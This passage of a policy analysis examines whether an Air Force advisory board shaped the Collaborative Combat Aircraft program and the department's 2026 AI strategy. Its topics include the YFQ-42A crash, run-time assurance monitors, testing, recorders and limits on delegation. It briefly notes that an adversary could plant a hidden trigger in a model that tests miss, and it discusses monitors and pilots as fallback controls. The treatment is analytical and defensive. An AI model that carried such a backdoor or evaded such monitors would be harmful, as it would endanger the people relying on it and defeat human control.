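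The board returned to the subject that year with a review of AFRL's work on CCA equipment, including sensors, weapons, processors and autonomy. In the board's terms of reference, *Science & Technology Review*, the department presented as settled its plans to build at least 1,000 CCAs, field the first in 2028 and have an early operational capability by 2030. The panel's job was to find gaps in the laboratory's research and opportunities to move that research into the program.

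The figure of 1,000 came from the department's own planning. In 2023, an official arrived at it by assuming two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The board's 2022 study could have contributed to the assumption of two per fighter, but before the study was finished, Kendall had suggested a range that included two.

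The 2024 review probably came too late to affect the first test aircraft. The board most likely voted on it at its June 25 meeting, two months after the Air Force picked the two companies. The review could have changed the laboratory's research on equipment for later CCAs, but its findings are not public.

### Buying the software separately

The Air Force buys the CCA's mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. It owns a set of technical standards, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that every supplier has to follow so that the same software can run on different aircraft.

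This part of the program has the most in common with the board's 2020 study, in which the Air Force asked about software designs that are easier to verify. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains that engineers can leave the flight-certified software largely unchanged and add new functions in separate modules without risking the certification. As in run-time assurance, the most safety-critical part can then stay small and stable, which makes it easier to test.

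But the Air Force mainly gives commercial reasons for the arrangement. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of program slides, lists avoiding "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier because switching is too difficult. Skyborg, which had also built modular software that could move between aircraft, is a much better documented source for the design than the board. The board may have supported the same approach in 2020, but the program could have adopted it without the board.

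The Air Force has also tested autonomy on crewed aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, flew AI software on a modified F-16, and in April 2024 the first F-16s for a similar Air Force project, VENOM, arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board can switch the AI off, and so acts as both the monitor and the fallback in run-time assurance. But safety pilots are normal in flight testing, so their presence isn't evidence that the projects followed the board's advice.

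### The 2026 crash and the move to production

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, the General Atomics version of the CCA, crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The fault was therefore in the flight autonomy software, not in the AI that chooses maneuvers.

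The autopilot for fighter-style maneuvers was new. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said the company had used it on only about 43 flights, compared with almost 700,000 sorties for its standard autopilot. He also said that the aircraft has built-in limits on commands and that the new autopilot automatically scales commands with speed.

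Those limits are similar to the simple limiters that the Air Force had asked the board to look beyond in 2020. The crash shows how much an aircraft depends on correct figures for basic properties such as weight, and a safety monitor that used the same wrong figures could make the same mistake. But neither Alexander nor the company attributed the crash to the limits. There is little basis for saying that the crash resulted from ignoring the board's advice, or that the board had foreseen it.

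The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the crash together, changed the software and resumed flights by May 21. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, defended the policy of taking risks during testing so that fewer remain in operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying the program could learn even by "failing forward".

In June the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule. It also chose six suppliers of mission autonomy software, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received money for the first of two six-month competitions. The Air Force plans to select a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full license fee only if the software meets the needs of the people who use it in combat.

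These contracts fell after Hegseth ordered the board's members removed and before new members were appointed, so any influence from the board most likely came from its earlier studies.

The Air Force still intends to field about 1,000 CCAs, but in June it expected to buy only a little over 150 by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that by September the service was planning for at least 500 by 2032. Weapons tests are also beginning. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on December 1 that a YFQ-42A had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

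### Who gets credit for the program

Kendall's planning teams are the most likely source of the program's requirements. They worked on the threat from China, the aircraft's range, speed and weapons, and how pilots would control it. Their leaders also oversaw requirements and purchasing. In their opening statements in November 2022, the generals credited this planning, the laboratory's research, flight experiments and industry, but did not mention the board.

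AFRL has the best claim to credit for the early autonomy software. According to an AFRL fact sheet (2022), the laboratory's experiments with autonomous aircraft helped shape investment decisions for both Skyborg and the CCA's autonomy program. The laboratory has an interest in taking credit, but White's remarks about the autonomy core support the claim.

DARPA's contribution was also technical. CSIS lists six research projects that prepared the way for the CCA: two from DARPA, three from AFRL and one from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. The list includes no study by the board.

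The Mitchell Institute's documented contribution was to help make the case for buying more aircraft. In September 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, warned that the existing fighter fleet would fail in plausible wars with China over Taiwan. CSIS traces some of the analysis behind Kelly's warning to the institute. That analysis helps explain why the Air Force wanted a cheaper way to expand its fleet, but it does not explain the CCA's design.

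CSIS viewed the program largely favorably, welcoming the request for $8.9 billion over five years, the continued competition between companies and the separate purchase of software. It calculated that the CCA program would spend more in its first two years than the six earlier projects had spent in ten. One of its concerns was that the Air Force might make the software standards so restrictive that companies would have little room to innovate.

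The Congressional Research Service was more neutral. It credited a decade of work by the Air Force, DARPA and AFRL, and suggested that Congress examine the number of aircraft, the plans for testing them and the risks of relying more on autonomy. It did not mention the board, though the board had studied both autonomy risks and CCA testing. This omission is weak evidence against influence, because a short history of a weapons program naturally focuses on the organizations that funded and built it, and the analyst may not have had access to the board's reports.

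## Did the board change how the Air Force applies AI ethical principles?

There is no public evidence that the board changed how the Air Force applies the Pentagon's AI ethical principles. The department's 2026 AI strategy repeats some of the board's advice on data, skills and testing, but other advisers had recommended the same things and the Pentagon had ordered some of them. Two of the board's more distinctive ideas, engineering limits on what AI may do and recorders for later audits, have no counterpart in the strategy.

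### The five principles

The Defense Innovation Board voted for the principles in October 2019. According to a May 2021 memo from the Department of Defense, the Pentagon adopted them on February 21, 2020. In summary, they are:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
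- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand how the AI works, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI system has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

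The Pentagon softened some of the Defense Innovation Board's wording. In the board's version, reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*, people would also remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the Pentagon would try to "avoid" unintended bias. In the adopted text, reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*, the Pentagon left out outcomes and promised only to "minimize" bias.

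The Scientific Advisory Board's 2022 study took the principles as given, so it could have influenced only how the department applied them. Much about applying them was still undecided, because an engineer cannot work out what to build from a phrase like "appropriate levels of judgment."

### The 2022 study of responsible AI

The board's task was to make AI for combat safer without slowing operations. According to the abstract quoted by Inside Defense, the panel looked for ways to "deploy AI at speed and scale" while respecting the AI ethical principles, American ethical norms and the law of armed conflict. It also had to consider wider public concerns.

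The board held that AI should augment human judgment in lethal decisions. For example, AI could point out a likely missile launcher and show the pilot the supporting images, but the pilot would decide whether to attack it.

The board made four recommendations, the first of which was to invest in physical and digital infrastructure. It also advised keeping track of people with AI skills and adopting four technical safeguards.

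**Data provenance** is a record of where data came from and what people did to it. Suppose a contractor mislabels buses as missile launchers in a batch of photographs. Good records let engineers find every AI model that learned from that batch and retrain it.

**Continuous verification and validation** means checking after every change to a system that it still meets its specification and its users' needs. An average score is not enough, as this invented example of an image recognition system shows.

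| Test images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 daytime | 855 (95%) | 891 (99%) |
| 100 nighttime | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All 1,000 | 945 (94.5%) | 961 (96.1%) |

The new version is better overall but makes three times as many mistakes at night, so a squadron that flies at night would be worse off with it. The board also wanted adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, for instance with decoys or altered images.

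**Engineering limits on delegation** restrict what AI is able to do. An order that AI must not fire weapons depends on people obeying it. Engineers can also leave the AI unconnected to the weapon release, so that it can recommend an attack but cannot launch one. With run-time assurance, by contrast, the AI has control until a monitor takes it away.

Recorders log an AI system's behavior, much as a flight data recorder logs an aircraft's. After a mistaken attack, investigators would need to know which version of the software was running, what the sensors detected, what the AI recommended and what the pilot did next. They could then tell whether the AI misidentified the target or the pilot overrode a correct warning.

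These safeguards would turn the principles into engineering tasks. But they follow fairly naturally from the principles, so the board's influence is hard to detect. For example, the reliable principle already includes testing throughout a system's life, so an Air Force office could have decided on continuous testing without reading the board's study.

### Posts, guidance and doctrine before 2026

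The department's responsible AI posts and guidance are weak evidence of the board's influence, because the Pentagon was already pressing for this work. A May 2021 Pentagon memo reaffirmed the principles and addressed how to put them into practice. The Department of the Air Force lists that memo on its public AI strategy page, along with the Pentagon's implementation plan, which emphasizes governance, workforce development and managing AI throughout its life cycle.

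In 2022 the department also gave the commander of the 96th Operations Group the additional job of chief of AI test and operations, making one officer responsible for AI testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), this was a positive step, but the officer lacked the authority to make changes across the department. The board's study dates from the same year, so the department may have decided on the appointment before the board finished.

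The Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on AI came late enough to draw on the study. But doctrine guides commanders in using a capability and does not set specifications for contractors. Even if a commander followed advice to be careful about delegating decisions to AI, the aircraft would still need engineering limits and recorders in its design. The note also came after the National Academies' report, so any general advice it gives about trust or testing could have come from that report.

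### The 2026 AI strategy

The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared its new AI strategy for publication on April 17, 2026. In the foreword, Secretary Troy Meink called for a move from "deliberate experimentation" to using AI across the department. The strategy has few technical requirements because an implementation plan will follow.

Several of the department's aims resemble the board's advice. The department wants trustworthy, well-governed data and plans to test AI continuously for capability, safety and resistance to cyberattack. It also plans to consider "Special Experience Identifiers", codes in personnel records that mark particular experience, to help put AI specialists in the right jobs.

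The strategy is also close to the board's view of human judgment. The department describes its goal as human-machine teaming that "augments warfighter decision-making", but this is a general statement about AI, with no specific rule for lethal decisions.

However, the strategy shifts the department's internal Data and AI Board, which is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board, from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". The department also plans to favor vendors that allow their AI to be used for "any lawful purpose".

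The strategy names neither the Scientific Advisory Board nor the AI ethical principles. It has its own guiding principles, which cover the mission, agility and readiness. It still addresses some of the older concerns. For example, the department wants its AI workforce to understand the risks of unintended bias in data and algorithms.

### Who else gave the same advice?

The National Academies' report is the most likely alternative source for the parts of the strategy that resemble the board's advice. Department leaders asked for the study, which took more than a year and came out in September 2023. Its findings are public, so officials could use them without access to the board's restricted report.

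The committee found that the department was testing AI with improvised methods and had no standard process for it. According to *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), the committee thought the department was no further behind than most other organizations.

The committee recommended continuous testing, better data collection and management, and "red-teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also wanted the department to track people with AI skills throughout their careers and to add instruments to systems in use so that testers could log changes in performance. These instruments resemble the board's recorders, but they are mainly for catching declining performance, while the board wanted to make later audits possible.

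May Casterline, the committee's co-chair, explained in an interview with Federal News Network why AI needs continuous testing. The Air Force has traditionally tested a bomber or fighter before handing it to the units that fly it. But AI needs retraining on new data from the field, and each round can change its behavior, so a test that an AI system passed last year may reveal little about the version in use today.

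The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that advised the government, recommended this before either panel did. In March 2021 it recommended that every military service make testing a continuous part of development and use, and monitor systems while they operate. The National Academies explicitly repeated that recommendation. The department's public AI strategy page includes the commission's report but not the board's study.

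Some of the Air Force's 2026 strategy has an even more direct source, the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January 2026, which the Air Force's strategy cites. Hegseth ordered the services to update their data catalogs within 30 days and submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent within 60. The Air Force would have had to address both subjects in 2026 whatever the board had advised.

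| The board's advice | Closest match in the department's 2026 strategy | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Cloud computing, shared tools and computing at forward locations | The Pentagon's 2026 strategy |
| Data provenance | Trustworthy, well-governed data, with no explicit requirement to record its origin | National Academies; Pentagon data policy |
| Tracking AI skills | Possible use of personnel codes and job tags | National Academies; Hegseth's order for talent plans |
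| Continuous and adversarial testing | Continuous testing and protection from AI-specific threats, with no mention of red-teaming | National Security Commission on AI; National Academies |
| Engineering limits on delegation | None | |
| Recorders for later audit | None | |

The strategy does not follow the National Academies closely either. The committee's central proposal was a "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian with authority across the department, but the strategy names no such person.

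The department has visibly followed outside advice before. The National Academies cited the department's response to their 2015 study as a successful model for creating such a post. That study had recommended making one senior leader responsible for experimentation. The Academies have an interest in showing that their advice works, but they identify a specific recommendation and the department's response to it. There is no similar public account for the board's responsible AI study.

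### The case for speed and the case for safeguards

The department's main argument for speed is that it already faces threats too fast, numerous and complex for people to handle alone. Hegseth went further in the Pentagon's January strategy, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

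Delay can be dangerous. If a new AI system would warn pilots of missiles sooner, people could die because of an extra year of testing. Opponents may also accept more risk. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reported experts' warnings that the military must prepare for fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight.

But this argument depends on the AI working in combat, which is hard to know without testing. The National Academies' committee warned that AI can fail in unexpected ways when conditions differ from its training data. An enemy could also plant a hidden trigger in a model, and current tests might not find it before it activated. Making a model more resistant to attack often makes it less accurate, so the department cannot always choose the most secure version.

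The committee also argued that rigorous testing would help the department field more AI, rather than mainly slow it down, because users would have good reason to rely on the systems. How far this is true depends on the kind of testing. A four-month test campaign cannot fit into Hegseth's 30-day window, but engineers could run a standing set of automated tests on every new version. The board's advice on continuous testing is therefore compatible with much of what the department wants.

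The conflict is sharper over who can waive a safeguard. The department wants testers to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist", and to challenge any requirement not set by law that adds no direct value for the people fighting. Officials can take unresolved obstacles to the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon adopted the ethical principles as policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive a safeguard based only on them.

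The department still plans for assurance, with the level of trustworthiness matched to the risk of the mission. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, a spokesperson said the department would balance rapid fielding with "statutory rigor". That commitment covers what the law requires. The board's recorders and engineering limits would offer protection only if someone required them and kept them in place.

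The policy on "any lawful purpose" concerns the limits some AI companies place on how customers may use their models. The department argues that US law, not company policy, should govern how the military uses AI. This doesn't directly contradict the board, because the Air Force could buy a model without company restrictions and have its own engineers limit what the model controls. But if the Air Force removes the companies' restrictions without adding its own, fewer safeguards will remain.

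### Airmen's trust and Kendall's remarks

Airmen's trust in AI is a practical problem as well as an ethical one. Pilots may ignore a correct warning if they trust AI too little, or miss its mistakes if they trust it too much. The National Academies' committee therefore aimed for "justified confidence", which users gain as they learn what a system can and can't do.

The Air Force still had this problem in September 2026. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. The board's workforce advice was also still relevant four years after its study. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) covered a report by RAND, a research organization, that proposed building AI skills through a series of certificates.

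One way to build trust is to give AI narrow jobs. Major General Luke Cropsey, then in charge of the Air Force's battle network programs, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when AI's uses are restricted, operators have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check its work. This resembles the board's advice to limit delegation, but Cropsey was describing a choice about where to use AI, which a later commander could change more easily than an engineering limit.

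Frank Kendall, who led the department when the board did its study, has since argued for delegating more decisions to AI in some circumstances. At a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026, he said that people should let AI decide once it is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). This goes beyond the board's position that AI should augment human judgment.

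Kendall's condition is hard to meet, however. To show that AI makes better decisions, the Air Force would need to compare AI's mistakes with people's under realistic conditions, including attempts to deceive the AI. The board's testing and recorders would help provide that evidence. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall also saw simulations and exercises as key to operators' trust in CCAs. Kendall was speaking as a former official, so his remarks are not department policy, and they do not show what he thought of the board's advice in 2022.

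### Do the 2020 principles still apply?

The Pentagon does not appear to have formally withdrawn the principles, but since January 2026 its leaders have changed what "responsible AI" means.

In September 2025, the *Responsible AI* page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) still presented the principles as a commitment the office was putting into practice. Four months later, Hegseth announced that "gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He redefined responsible AI around truthful answers and the military's mission, and rejected what he called social justice influences.

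Hegseth's remarks are hard to reconcile with the equitable principle, at least with its name. The principle's text is about minimizing unintended bias, which can be purely technical. For example, a system that recognizes enemy vehicles well in deserts but poorly in forests has a bias that commanders would want to fix. The remarks don't make clear whether fixing such a bias still counts as applying the principle.

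In the January strategy, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his directives. The strategy does not mention or rescind the 2020 principles. The department's AI strategy page still listed the 2021 memo in March 2026, and the website of the Pentagon's chief information officer still carried Lopez's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) in June. Old pages often stay online after a policy changes, so this is only modest evidence that the principles remain in force.

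President Trump replaced the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI in June 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the new memorandum calls for "robust, steerable, controllable" AI and keeps commanders accountable. These aims overlap with the responsible, reliable and governable principles, but the White House's summary does not mention the principles.

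The memorandum also orders an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which could clarify what the principles now require. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Without a clear definition, engineers would struggle to decide which systems need the limits on delegation that the board recommended.
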